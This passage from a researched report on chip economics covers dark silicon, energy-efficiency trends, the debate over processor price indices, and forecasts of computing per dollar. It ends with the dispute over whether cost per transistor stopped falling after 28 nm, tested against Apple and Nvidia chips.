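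Amdahl's law gives the size of this loss. If a share s of the work has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n). The next table compares the speedup from 4, 16 or 64 small cores with the speed that Pollack's rule gives for one large core of the same total area. Speeds are relative to a single small core.

| Area, in small cores | One large core | Small cores, all work parallel | Small cores, 10 percent sequential |
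|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 6.4 |
| 64 | 8 | 64 | 8.8 |

If a tenth of the work must run in sequence, 64 small cores are only slightly faster than the one large core. By the two rules, the large core is faster when the sequential share is above 1 ÷ (√n + 1), which is a third of the work for 4 cores, a fifth for 16 and a ninth for 64. Both rules are rough, and the comparison leaves out heat, which favors the small cores. Still, the comparison explains why makers of desktop processors added cores slowly and kept each one large, while GPUs, whose work is almost entirely parallel, came to have thousands of small arithmetic units.

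### Dark silicon and specialized circuits

Adding cores did not remove the limit on power. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) predicted that chips with several simpler cores would reach it again within a few years, now for the whole chip. Hardavellas's figures show why. At the higher clock, ten times the transistors draw nearly five times the power, so a chip with a fixed power budget can run only about a fifth of them at that speed. It could run about two thirds at the old clock.

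Engineers call the part of a chip that has to stay off "dark silicon" and a part that runs slowly to save power "dim silicon". Which part is dark changes from moment to moment, as the chip turns blocks down or off to avoid overheating. Rieger notes that the loss depends on the user. The owner of a personal computer seldom notices it, because the machine is idle most of the time and can run one core fast while the others are inactive. The operator of a server farm that works at full speed around the clock pays for silicon it cannot fully use.

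Dark silicon gave designers a reason to add specialized circuits. If a chip can't power all its transistors at once, it may as well include circuits that run only some of the time but are very efficient when they do. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy on overhead, such as fetching and interpreting instructions, most of which a circuit built for one kind of task avoids. Rieger puts the gain in performance per watt at 10 to 100 times or more. The best-known example is the GPU, which was first built to draw three-dimensional scenes but proved useful for other arithmetic on long lists of numbers, including training neural networks. Horowitz and colleagues had already observed in 2005 that specialization could cut the power for a task by orders of magnitude, more than any other method, but that each specialized design requires knowledge of the particular task.

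Dark silicon also weakens the link between cheaper transistors and cheaper computing. A maker pays for the whole die, including any part the chip can't keep running. If half the area is dark on average, each working circuit costs twice as much as it would if the whole die could run.

### The gains of 2010 to 2017

Rieger's second table shows what was left of the gains once designers had adapted.

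| Source of the gain, 2010 to 2017 | Performance | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer pitch from better printing machines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finer pitch from mask corrections and repeated exposures | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Added cost of repeated exposures | | | 0.87 |
| Lower voltage | | 1.11 | |
| Denser transistor structures | | | 1.21 |
| Other increases in the cost of silicon | | | 0.87 |
| Processor and circuit design | 1.40 | 1.27 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
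| Slightly slower clocks | | 1.07 | |
| Total per two years | 1.75 | 1.89 | 0.71 to 1.43 |

The resolution of the machines that print chip patterns stalled until extreme ultraviolet machines arrived in 2019. Meanwhile, engineers kept shrinking the pitch to about 0.8 times its previous value every two years. They did this by computing distorted masks that print as the intended shape, and by splitting one dense pattern into several coarser ones, which they printed in turn. The second method adds steps, which raises the cost.

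Lowering the voltage had given a factor of 2.25 every two years in the late 1990s, but now it gave 1.11. Most of that smaller gain came with the finFET, a transistor introduced in 2012 whose channel stands upright like a fin, so the gate controls it from more than one side. A finFET takes up less room and leaks less, and the lower leakage allowed one more small cut in voltage. Design had become the largest source of both speed and power savings.

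Design is also the reason for the wide range in the cost column. At the top of the range, a circuit gets 1.43 times cheaper every two years. At the bottom, Rieger again applies Pollack's rule, under which 1.4 times the performance takes twice the area, and also allows for dark and dim silicon. The cost figure then falls to 0.71, meaning the silicon needed for the same work costs about 40 percent more than it did two years earlier. In the late 1990s, even the bottom of the range was a large gain.

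The performance total of 1.75 is probably too high for a single program. It includes a factor of 1.25 for faster-switching circuits, but by the table's entry for power, clocks in these years slowed by about 7 percent every two years. A program that ran on one core gained the factor of 1.40 from design less that 7 percent, or about 1.3 every two years. Using 1.3 instead of 1.75 lowers the combined gain from between 2.4 and 4.7 to between 1.8 and 3.5. Programs that could use several cores did better. Rieger's sample consists of general-purpose microprocessors, and Rieger expects the gains from design to be far larger on GPUs and other specialized chips.

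### Energy efficiency slows after 2000

Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, estimated how many computations whole computers do per kilowatt-hour of electricity at full load. They combined existing estimates of computing speed with measurements of power for machines from ENIAC, an electronic computer announced in 1946, to the PCs of 2009. Computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years over the whole period, a trend now known as Koomey's law. For personal computers alone, from 1975, the figure doubled every 1.52 years.

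Five years later, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger reported in Electronic Design that the doubling time for efficiency had lengthened to about 2.6 years around 2000. At that rate, efficiency rises about 14-fold in a decade, compared with about 83-fold when it doubles every 1.57 years.

Koomey and colleagues had found no such break in the first study, although their data ran to 2009. This is perhaps partly because they fitted a single line to more than sixty years of data, and a bend in the last nine years hardly moves such a line. They had more than a few machines for only four of the years after 2000, and within each of those years the best and worst machines differed by a factor of two or three. The later estimate fits what happened to voltage. It is also supported by a separate set of tests, in which the efficiency of servers at full load doubled every 2.9 years between 2009 and 2016. For GPUs,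 Sun and colleagues found that arithmetic speed per watt doubled every three to four years.

Naffziger and Koomey point out that most computers rarely run at full load. A laptop works at its peak for perhaps 1 to 2 percent of the time, so its electricity use depends mostly on its idle power, which designers had reduced rapidly. The efficiency of AMD's notebook processors in typical use doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016. Server efficiency improved at the same rate when measured at 10 percent of capacity, a common load in company data centers. These gains are limited, because once idle power is close to zero, most of the energy goes to computing again. Lower idle power also does little for machines that are always busy. Large operators such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon kept their servers much busier, and their efficiency improved at about the slower full-load rate. Forecasts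 of computing from a fixed supply of electricity should use that slower rate when the machines will run at full load.

These figures don't match the result of multiplying Rieger's columns, which is a 3.3-fold increase in performance per watt every two years from 2010 to 2017. Rieger's power figures are for one circuit, but a new processor has many more circuits than the old one, and they all draw power when they work. The measurements of whole computers are the better guide to how much electricity real machines use.

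### Whether the Dennard years were the exception

Rieger ends with the thought that the decade of falling voltage may have been "an anomaly in the big picture", and that progress has since returned to normal. The comparison rests on these rates, each for two years:

| Period | Performance | Power | Cost | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the early 1990s | 1.40 | 1.27 | 1.61 | 2.9 |
| 1995 to 2000 | 2.28 | 1.99 | 1.58 to 2.26 | 7.2 to 10.3 |
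| 2010 to 2017 | 1.75 | 1.89 | 0.71 to 1.43 | 2.4 to 4.7 |

In the late 1990s, chipmakers had two sources of improvement that they could use only once. The first was that the patterns on chips had been coarser than the printing machines could manage. Chipmakers could therefore shrink the pitch to 0.62 times its previous size every two years, until the patterns reached the machines' limit at about the 90 nm node. Since then the pitch has shrunk to about 0.8 times its previous size every two years, as it did before the 1990s. The second was the supply voltage, which had stayed at 5 volts for so long that chipmakers could cut it fivefold before leakage stopped them.

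Koomey and colleagues, however, found no hump in energy efficiency in the 1990s. Efficiency had doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, from 1946 to 1958, and faster still when transistors replaced tubes. Each era seems to have had its own source of gains. In the 1980s it was the switch to CMOS, the type of circuit still in use. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that CMOS let a processor run on about a tenth of the power that the older type needed. Rieger's early figures miss gains of this sort. Judged by the efficiency of whole computers, the unusual period is the one after 2000, when the gains from lowering the voltage ran out and no source of similar size replaced them in general-purpose processors.

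The late 1990s were exceptional for the speed of a single processor, but probably not for efficiency. The return to the old combined rate did not bring back the old split, in which cost improved the most. From 2010 to 2017 most of the gain was in speed and power, while the cost of a circuit improved by a factor of 1.43 at best and may have worsened. A forecaster who applied Rieger's "normal" rate from the earlier period to prices would have expected circuits to become about 11 times cheaper in a decade. Based on Rieger's later figures, they would become at most six times cheaper.

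## Computing per dollar as one number: price statistics and forecasts up to the mid-2010s

Rieger kept speed, power and cost in separate columns, but economists and forecasters mostly wanted one number, computing per dollar. Economists needed it to measure the computer industry's output when its products changed every year. Forecasters used it to estimate when an ordinary buyer could afford a computer as powerful as the human brain. Computing per dollar rises when chips get cheaper and also when they get faster, so it does not show how makers split the gains from smaller transistors between the two.

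### Quality-adjusted prices

Suppose a processor costs $200, and a year later its maker sells a successor that runs 30 percent faster for the same price. The old amount of speed now costs $200 ÷ 1.3, or $154. A quality-adjusted price index, which corrects for such improvements, would fall by 23 percent, just as it would if the maker had kept the old speed and cut the price to $154.

Statisticians have two main ways to make the correction. A matched-model index compares each model's price with its price a few months earlier and averages the changes. It never compares a new model with an old one, so if the old chip in the example stays at $200 when its successor appears, the index does not change. The index captures the gain only if the maker cuts the old chip's price to about $154 at that point.

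A hedonic index compares different models by fitting an equation that relates price to quality. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, did this for Intel's desktop processors, with scores on a standard set of test programs (SPEC) as the measure of quality. For each pair of neighboring years they fitted

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (0 in the first year, 1 in the second)

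Here d gives the change in price between the two years for a chip of the same performance, and b measures how steeply price rises with performance among chips on sale at the same time. If b is 1, a chip that is 30 percent faster costs 30 percent more, and the example again gives a fall of 23 percent. But for most of the years after 2006, Byrne and colleagues estimated b at about 2.6. At that value, a chip that is 30 percent faster costs about twice as much (1.3 to the power of 2.6 is 1.98), so a successor that offers the extra speed at the old price counts as a price cut of about half. A hedonic index can therefore fall much faster than the price of a unit of computing.

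### The dispute over processor prices after 2004

Until 2004, every method showed processor prices falling by 40 to 50 percent a year. After that, the decline in the official producer price index, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, slowed sharply. Byrne and colleagues found no slowdown when they measured quality by performance. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, measured quality by technical features such as clock speed, number of cores and power draw, and found a slowdown about as large as the one in the official index.

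| Average fall in price per year | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Byrne and colleagues, quality measured by performance | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Byrne and colleagues, quality measured by technical features | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Flamm, quality measured by technical features | 50% | 27% | 7% |

Flamm's row combines several shorter periods that run from December 2001 to July 2014, so its dates match the column headings only roughly.

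Part of the disagreement comes from a change in Intel's list pricing. Within a year of launch, Intel cut the list price of every desktop model introduced in 2000 and 2001, about 60 percent of those introduced from 2004 to 2009, and about 20 percent of those introduced from 2010 to 2012. In Flamm's data, list prices of existing models have rarely changed since 2014. A matched-model index built on such prices will flatten. When Byrne and colleagues applied that method to Intel's list prices, the index fell 50, 23 and 5 percent a year in the three periods, almost the same as the official figures.

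Nobody outside Intel knows what large customers paid. Byrne and colleagues suggested that Intel may have kept charging the list price for old chips, in which case their sales would have fallen as better chips appeared, or may have given growing discounts that it did not publish. In both cases the list prices of old chips are misleading, so Byrne and colleagues used only prices from a chip's first four quarters on sale. They also noted that the performance of new desktop chips rose by 29 percent a year between 2004 and 2013, while the average list price of new chips fell by 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013. If new chips are both faster and cheaper than their predecessors, the quality-adjusted price must be falling.

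Flamm's main objection is that a chip's features affect its manufacturing cost as well as its speed, so an equation with performance alone leaves out things that influence the price. Flamm simulated a market in which the price of any given chip fell by $10 between two periods. A regression that included speed but omitted the other features put the fall at $75. Flamm also cites Sawyer and So, who reproduced the rapid decline for the years after 2009 and then added technical features to the performance scores. Statistical tests rejected leaving the features out, and the estimated decline was far smaller with them included. Both estimates used data from chips' early months, so the choice of quality measure produced the rapid decline.

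Flamm then looked for hidden discounts in retail prices. For 163 Intel models sold online between 2000 and 2010, the relation between retail and list prices did not change after 2006. One would expect a change if Intel had begun to discount older chips more heavily. In reply to an earlier version of this argument, Byrne and colleagues wrote that retail prices are weak evidence of the terms that large computer makers get. The retail data also end in 2010, just before the years in which the estimates differ most.

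The feature-based method also has trouble when its equation relies heavily on clock speed, because chips made after clocks stalled then appear barely better than earlier ones. In Byrne and colleagues' version, the measured quality of new chips did not rise from 2010 to 2013, although their test scores did. Flamm's equation includes the chip's architecture, the basic design of a processor family, and gives each architecture its own price level. When a new architecture offers more speed for the same money, the gain is counted as an effect of the architecture, not of time. The index then falls only through price changes among architectures on sale in both months. This helps explain why Flamm's hedonic index stays close to a matched-model index of the same list prices.

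The economists did not settle the dispute. The Federal Reserve adopted a version of Byrne and colleagues' index for its industrial production statistics, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped publishing its microprocessor index in April 2015, apparently to protect confidential data. The useful quantity for a forecaster is price divided by performance, which neither regression measures. New chips were 29 percent faster and 11 percent cheaper each year, so the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31 percent a year. This figure probably overstates the decline, because the 11 percent comes from chips with published test scores, which were mostly expensive models in the early 2000s. Their average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–04 to $210 in 2010–13, while that of chips without scores fell only from $198 to $170.

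Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, calculated the cost of a unit of performance directly. They matched test scores to release prices for several hundred processors and averaged the results of four kinds of test. After conversion from the logarithms they report, the cost fell by about 36 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 19 percent from 2005 to 2015 and 3 percent from 2015 to 2022. The decline therefore did slow after 2005, but by less than the official index indicated.

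Research on AI has since cited these figures. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite Byrne and colleagues as finding that consumer prices of Intel processors fell by 42 percent a year from 2004 to 2013 while performance rose by 29 percent a year, and add that both trends increased performance per dollar. However, the 42 percent figure is for wholesale list prices in 2009–13, and it already includes the gain in performance. Combining the two rates would imply that computing per dollar grew 2.2-fold a year, or about 1,300-fold in nine years, whereas the list prices and test scores imply a 28-fold increase.

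### The long curves

Forecasters wanted a longer series than these economists had. For the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec collected speeds and prices of calculating machines back to about 1900. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil later drew a similar curve of calculations per second per $1,000. The economist William Nordhaus built the best-documented series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which covers 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiply them in 80. The cost of one unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the decline after the mid-1940s.

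No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so Nordhaus linked several. For machines up to about 1944 the measure is mostly the time an addition takes. Later machines have ratings based on instructions per second or on formulas that combine speed with memory, and the most recent have scores on test programs such as chess and image recognition. One of the formulas is Moravec's:

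power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2) ÷ ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8)

The numerator estimates how much information one instruction handles, and the denominator is an average instruction time in which additions count seven times as much as multiplications. For a machine with 32-bit words and a memory size of 2²⁰, or about a million, the numerator is 6 + 20 + 16 = 42. Doubling the memory raises it to 43, a gain of 2 percent, whereas halving the addition and multiplication times doubles the machine's power, so the formula almost entirely measures arithmetic speed.

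Nordhaus tested whether the links had introduced a drift by timing a Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Moravec's formula rated it 470 billion times as powerful as a person, close to the linked series' figure of 410 billion. Over shorter periods the choice of test matters more. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose by 68 percent a year on one set of tests for personal computers and by 86 percent a year on Nordhaus's own measure, though the samples of machines differed. Over ten years those rates give a 180-fold and a 490-fold improvement.

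The split can also change while the curve of computing per dollar stays smooth. Nordhaus lists the speed of the median machine in each decade separately from the median cost per unit of computing power. Subtracting the rate at which unit cost fell from the rate at which speed grew gives a rough estimate of how the cost of the machine itself changed.

| Change per year | Speed of the machine | Cost per unit of computing | Implied cost of the machine |
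|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 1950s | +60% | −32% | +9% |
| 1950s to 1960s | +55% | −35% | +1% |
| 1960s to 1970s | +28% | −27% | −6% |
| 1970s to 1980s | +8% | −25% | −19% |
| 1980s to 1990s | +71% | −52% | −19% |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | +44% | −45% | −21% |

From the 1960s to the 1980s the cost of computing fell at a nearly constant 25 to 27 percent a year. But the speed of the median machine grew by 28 percent a year at first and then by only 8 percent, and the rest of the gain came from cheaper machines. This matches Bell's history of those decades, when minicomputers and then personal computers joined the mainframes. In the 1990s speed began to grow quickly again. No one in 1985 could have forecast the speed of a typical 1995 computer from the trend in computing per dollar.

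Computing per dollar also depends on whether the price is for the processor or the whole computer. Nordhaus notes that in late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk, case, software and assembly, whose prices fell more slowly. This may help explain why the official price index for computers was falling more slowly than before if processors were still getting cheaper so quickly, a puzzle that Byrne and colleagues acknowledged, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*.

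A processor's price also includes the seller's margin. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that part of the fall in Intel's quality-adjusted microprocessor prices in the 1990s came from shrinking margins, nearly all the rest from better chips, and very little from a lower cost per chip. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel later warned against using chip prices to measure technical progress, even over moderately long periods.

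### What the forecasts predicted

In 1988 Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion calculations per second. Extending the curve, he expected this much computing in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

The supercomputer forecast was roughly right for a buyer who used personal computers instead. According to Nordhaus, a standard IBM supercomputer cost about $30,000 per billion FLOP/s in 2002, so 10 trillion FLOP/s would have cost about $300 million. Dell personal computers from 2004 could supply the same FLOP/s for about one thirty-fourth of the price, or about $9 million, not counting the cost of connecting them.

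The $1,000 forecast came true 13 years early, at least on paper. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card that went on sale in 2017 for $699, could do about 11 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. The forecast came true early partly because the meaning of "calculations per second" had changed. The card reached that speed only on work that divides among thousands of small circuits, whereas the machines on Moravec's original curve ran ordinary programs one instruction at a time.

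Kurzweil was much more optimistic. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he put the brain at 20 quadrillion calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. Moravec had extended a steady trend, but Kurzweil thought the trend was speeding up, with the doubling time shrinking from three years early in the 20th century to about one year by its end. In 2019, a graphics card costing about $1,000 did some 13 trillion 32-bit operations per second, less than a thousandth of the forecast.

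By the mid-2010s several people had updated such curves, and *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, brings the results together. Its main finding is that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, which is a doubling every 1.2 years. The figure for 2000 to 2014 comes from data by Muehlhauser and Rieber, in which millions of instructions per second per dollar rose about 3,000-fold.

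The agreement among the sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nordhaus drew heavily on Moravec's data, and so did Muehlhauser and Rieber. A separate table from Wikipedia gave a similar rate, but AI Impacts could not confirm its latest entry, which was less than a tenth of the lowest price the group could find. The growth rate also depends on the unit. Sandberg and Bostrom, in a 2008 study of what it would take to simulate a brain, found that instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years. Over half a century, total growth at these two rates differs by a factor of several hundred.

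Coyle and Hampton's figures suggest that the rate of tenfold every four years was too high even for 2000 to 2014. Over those 14 years, their average cost of a unit of performance fell about 60-fold, or about 180-fold on tests that use all of a processor's cores, which works out to a tenfold gain every six to eight years. Their sample leans toward server chips, which may explain part of the difference. But their scores come from running real programs, so they measure useful computing better than a count of instructions does.

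The forecasts did worst after the mid-2010s. A forecaster who extended the four-year rate from 2015 to 2022 would have expected general-purpose processors to deliver 56 times as much computing per dollar. In Coyle and Hampton's data, they delivered about twice as much on tests that use all the cores. On tests of a single task, the gain was about 50 percent for whole-number arithmetic, while computing became more expensive for arithmetic with fractional parts. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy computing, along with the chip shortages that began in 2020, may have raised those prices.

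In the same study, the cost of computing on graphics processors fell faster, by about 17 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, but a tenfold gain in computing per dollar still takes about 12 years at that rate. AI Impacts found a similar rate for the cheapest hardware from about 2011 to 2017, a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years.

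## Since 2011: the dispute over whether transistors still get cheaper

Computing per dollar improved more slowly after the mid-2010s, and one suspected cause is that transistors stopped getting cheaper as they shrank. Engineers, chip executives and analysts have argued about transistor costs since about 2011, when 28 nm chips were new. They agree that a finished wafer costs far more than it used to, but disagree about whether the extra transistors on it make up for the higher price.

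### Why wafers became dearer

From an Intel chart, Rieger estimates that the cost of a square millimeter of finished silicon rose by about 15 percent every two years after the 130 nm node, and by 30 to 35 percent after 22 nm. Over a decade, the first rate doubles the cost and the second roughly quadruples it.

Before that, better yields and occasional moves to larger wafers had offset most of the cost of extra steps. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm wafer, and many steps take about as long on either size. But yields stopped improving much once most dies worked, and the industry never adopted 450 mm wafers, which would have increased the area by another factor of 2.25.

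Meanwhile the number of steps grew faster. The best printing machines of the 2010s used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometers and could not print lines closer together than about 72 nanometers. To go finer, makers used multiple patterning. They either split a dense pattern between several masks or printed coarse lines, grew a thin layer of material along both sides of each line and used those layers as the pattern. The second method doubles the number of lines but takes another exposure to cut away the unwanted ones. Rieger attributes roughly half of the faster cost increase after 22 nm to these repeated steps.

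Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and can print in one exposure patterns that had needed several. They cost around $200 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, and chipmakers soon needed them for more and more layers. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) counts about 25 EUV layers in TSMC's first 3 nm process, N3B, almost double the number in N5. Some of those layers needed two EUV exposures, even though EUV was meant to avoid repeated exposures. For N3E, the version that most customers use, TSMC loosened some dimensions and cut the count to 19.

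All this equipment makes factories more expensive. Bajarin estimates that the capacity to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16, the two nodes after 3 nm. A factory of that size processes three million wafers if it runs full for five years, so the investment per wafer is about $5,300 at N5 and $9,300 to $10,000 at the newer nodes. One reason for the jump is that chipmakers can reuse less of their equipment. They could previously move 60 to 70 percent of it to the next node, but much less is useful at N2, where the gate surrounds the transistor's channel on all sides, or at A16, which also has power wires on the back of the chip.

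### What a wafer sells for

TSMC does not publish its prices, which vary with the customer and the size of the order, so every figure here is an estimate or a leak. The main list in the table below comes from reported prices compiled in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*. Bajarin's figures are for Apple and come from a supply-chain report described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*. Khan and Mann's *AI Chips* (2020), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives modeled prices.

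The price of a 3 nm wafer is the most disputed. Before production began, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and models their cost, projected a price below $20,000, while some of its customers insisted it would be $20,000 to $25,000. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, reports that TSMC's accounts later showed a volume price thousands of dollars below $20,000. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites supply-chain sources for a much higher figure.

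| Node | Year | Reported price per wafer | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 | |
| 40 nm | 2008 | $2,600 | |
| 28 nm | 2014 | $3,000 | $5,000 (Bajarin, for Apple's 2013 chip) |
| 10 nm | 2016 | $6,000 | |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 | $9,346 (CSET) |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 | $16,988 (CSET) |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $18,000 to $20,000 | $18,000 (Bajarin); $25,000 to $27,000 (TrendForce) |
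| N2 | 2025 | $30,000 | Less than $30,000 (Jones) |
| A16 | 2026 | Up to $45,000 | |

On the main list, the price rose by half in the ten years to 2014 and then tenfold in the next eleven.

### The claim that the saving ended at 28 nm

Zvi Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, a company that develops chips with several layers of transistors and so stands to gain if ordinary shrinking loses its appeal. *Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?* (Or-Bach, 2012) used a chart by the consultancy IBS to argue that further shrinks no longer lowered the average cost of a transistor. In a longer version, Or-Bach (2014) called 28 nm the last node of Moore's law, arguing that makers could still double the number of transistors on a chip but could no longer lower the cost of each one.

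The 2014 argument has two parts. The first divides wafer prices, from an Nvidia chart, by the number of logic gates on a wafer. In IBS's calculation, the rising price offset most of the gain in density. The second is that most of the area of an average system-on-chip, which combines processors, memory and other functions on one die, was not logic. More than 65 percent was SRAM, the fast memory next to the logic, and another 10 percent or more was analog circuits and external connections, which barely shrink.

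Or-Bach expected two nodes of shrinking, from 28 nm to 16 or 14 nm, to make logic up to four times as dense but SRAM only about 1.1 times. On those figures, a chip that is 65 percent SRAM, 25 percent logic and 10 percent analog shrinks to 0.59 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.75 of its old area, so it costs more to make if the new wafer costs over a third more than the old one. Or-Bach thought even this was optimistic, because signals slow down on thinner wires and designers must add circuits to boost them.

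The claim got new support in 2023, when Milind Shah of Google presented a chart at IEDM, the main conference on transistor technology, showing the cost of 100 million gates at each node relative to 28 nm. Or-Bach quotes the slide's conclusion that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen." Shah meant that cost per transistor had stopped falling to 0.7 of its previous level at each node. Tom's Hardware read the curve as flat or even rising. Neither account gives the wafer prices, densities and yields behind the chart, so outsiders can check the conclusion only by recalculating the costs from other data.

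Intel's executives disputed the claim at the time. Holt told a conference in 2016 that cost per unit of area had begun to rise faster, but that Intel had raised density more than usual and so kept the cost per transistor on its historical path through 14 nm. *Intel -- The Litmus Test* (Or-Bach, 2015) discusses a chart by the Intel fellow Vivek Singh that showed cost per transistor falling faster at 14 and 10 nm. Intel wanted investors and customers to believe in further shrinks, and Or-Bach wanted them to consider an alternative. The two sides also used different data, Intel's on the cost of making its own wafers and Or-Bach's on the prices foundries charged.

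### Apple's phone chips

Apple's phone processors make a good test because Apple has used nearly every new node and kept its dies at about the same size. In Bajarin's figures, the wafer price rose from $5,000 for the 28 nm A7 in 2013 to $18,000 for the 3 nm A18 Pro in 2024. Over the same period, transistors per chip rose from 1 billion to 20 billion.

Goto (2020) gives the A7's area as 102 square millimeters. Analysts who ground down the A18 Pro measured about 105, according to heise online's *Apple launches two processor chips for the iPhone 16 and 16 Pro*. The next table gives the wafer price per transistor, which is the wafer price divided by the wafer's 70,700 square millimeters, multiplied by the die's area and divided by its number of transistors. The prices for the A11 and A12 come from the main list above, and the areas and transistor counts come from Goto.

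| Chip | Node | Area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | Wafer price | Silicon cost per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A7 | 28 nm | 102 | 1 | $5,000 | $7.20 |
| A11 | 10 nm | 89 | 4.3 | $6,000 | $1.76 |
| A12 | 7 nm | 83 | 6.9 | $10,000 | $1.71 |
| A18 Pro | 3 nm | 105 | 20 | $18,000 | $1.34 |

The cost per transistor fell by 81 percent from the A7 to the A18 Pro. Over six nodes (20, 16, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nm), the cost fell on average to about 0.75 of its previous level at each node, not far from the benchmark of 0.7 that Shah thought had disappeared. At the lower 28 nm price of $3,000, the A7's transistors cost $4.33 per billion and the fall is 69 percent. The transistor counts are rough, and TweakTown's *Apple A18 Pro, A18 SoC die sizes compared* notes that Apple has been unclear about them, but no plausible error in them would raise the A18 Pro's cost per transistor to the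 28 nm level.

Or-Bach's forecast for the two nodes after 28 nm also fails here. A chip that shrinks to 0.75 of its old area has 1.33 times its old density. Apple's A10, made at 16 nm, had about 26 million transistors per square millimeter, 2.7 times as many as the A7, which had about 10 million.

The timing, however, partly supports the sceptics, because most of the saving had already happened by 2017. From the A11 to the A18 Pro, cost per transistor fell by only 24 percent in seven years, about 4 percent a year. Bajarin found that density rose by 86 percent with the A11 and 69 percent with the A12. But from the A16 to the A18 Pro, TechSpot reports, the gains were in single digits, while wafers became more expensive.

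### A large graphics chip

The calculation for Apple ignores yield, which matters little for a die of 100 square millimeters but a great deal for an AI chip. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* disputed Shah's chart by comparing two Nvidia graphics chips. The GK104 of 2012, made at 28 nm, had 3.5 billion transistors, and the AD104 in the RTX 4070, made on a 5 nm-family process, has 35 billion. At the same cost per transistor, the newer die would cost ten times as much, which the magazine doubted because graphics card prices had risen far less.

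Card prices are weak evidence because they include margins, memory and assembly, but wafer prices support the same objection. Both dies measure about 294 square millimeters, so a wafer holds the same number of either. With equal yields, the newer die would cost ten times as much only if the price of a wafer had also risen tenfold, from $3,000 to $30,000 or from $5,000 to $50,000, but estimates for 5 nm wafers are around $17,000.

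However, yields may have differed. At these two densities, a 600-square-millimeter Nvidia die would hold about 7 billion transistors at 28 nm and 71 billion at 5 nm, and about 90 such dies fit on a wafer. By the standard yield model, e^(−area × defect density), 55 percent of the dies work if there is one defect for every 10 square centimeters, and 30 percent work if there are twice as many defects.

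| Assumptions | Cost per billion transistors, 28 nm | Cost per billion transistors, 5 nm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm wafer at $5,000, same defect rate | $14.20 | $4.80 | −66% |
| 28 nm wafer at $5,000, twice the defects at 5 nm | $14.20 | $8.80 | −38% |
| 28 nm wafer at $3,000, same defect rate | $8.50 | $4.80 | −43% |
| 28 nm wafer at $3,000, twice the defects at 5 nm | $8.50 | $8.80 | +3% |

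Shah's flat curve appears only in the last row, which combines the cheapest 28 nm wafer with a much worse yield on the newer process. Those assumptions can fit a large chip in the first year of a new node, but they fit a mature node poorly. They also count as waste the faulty dies that makers sell with a section switched off. Most likely, transistors on large dies got cheaper between 28 nm and 5 nm, but by less than transistors on phone chips.

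Most of that saving probably came before 5 nm. CSET estimated that a GPU-sized chip would cost $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. Dividing the wafer prices by these costs gives about 40 working chips per wafer at 7 nm and 71 at 5 nm, so the model implies that 5 nm is 1.8 times as dense, close to TSMC's stated 1.84 for logic. Patel and Ahmad, citing measurements by the site Angstronomics, put the real gain at about 1.52. With that figure, the 5 nm chip would cost about $279, 20 percent more than the 7 nm one.

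CSET's absolute costs are uncertain too. In a critique on SemiWiki, Scotten Jones reconstructed TSMC's spending factory by factory and checked the total against the company's accounts. He found that CSET's capital costs per wafer differ more from the results at each smaller node.

### SRAM, design costs and the foundry's margin

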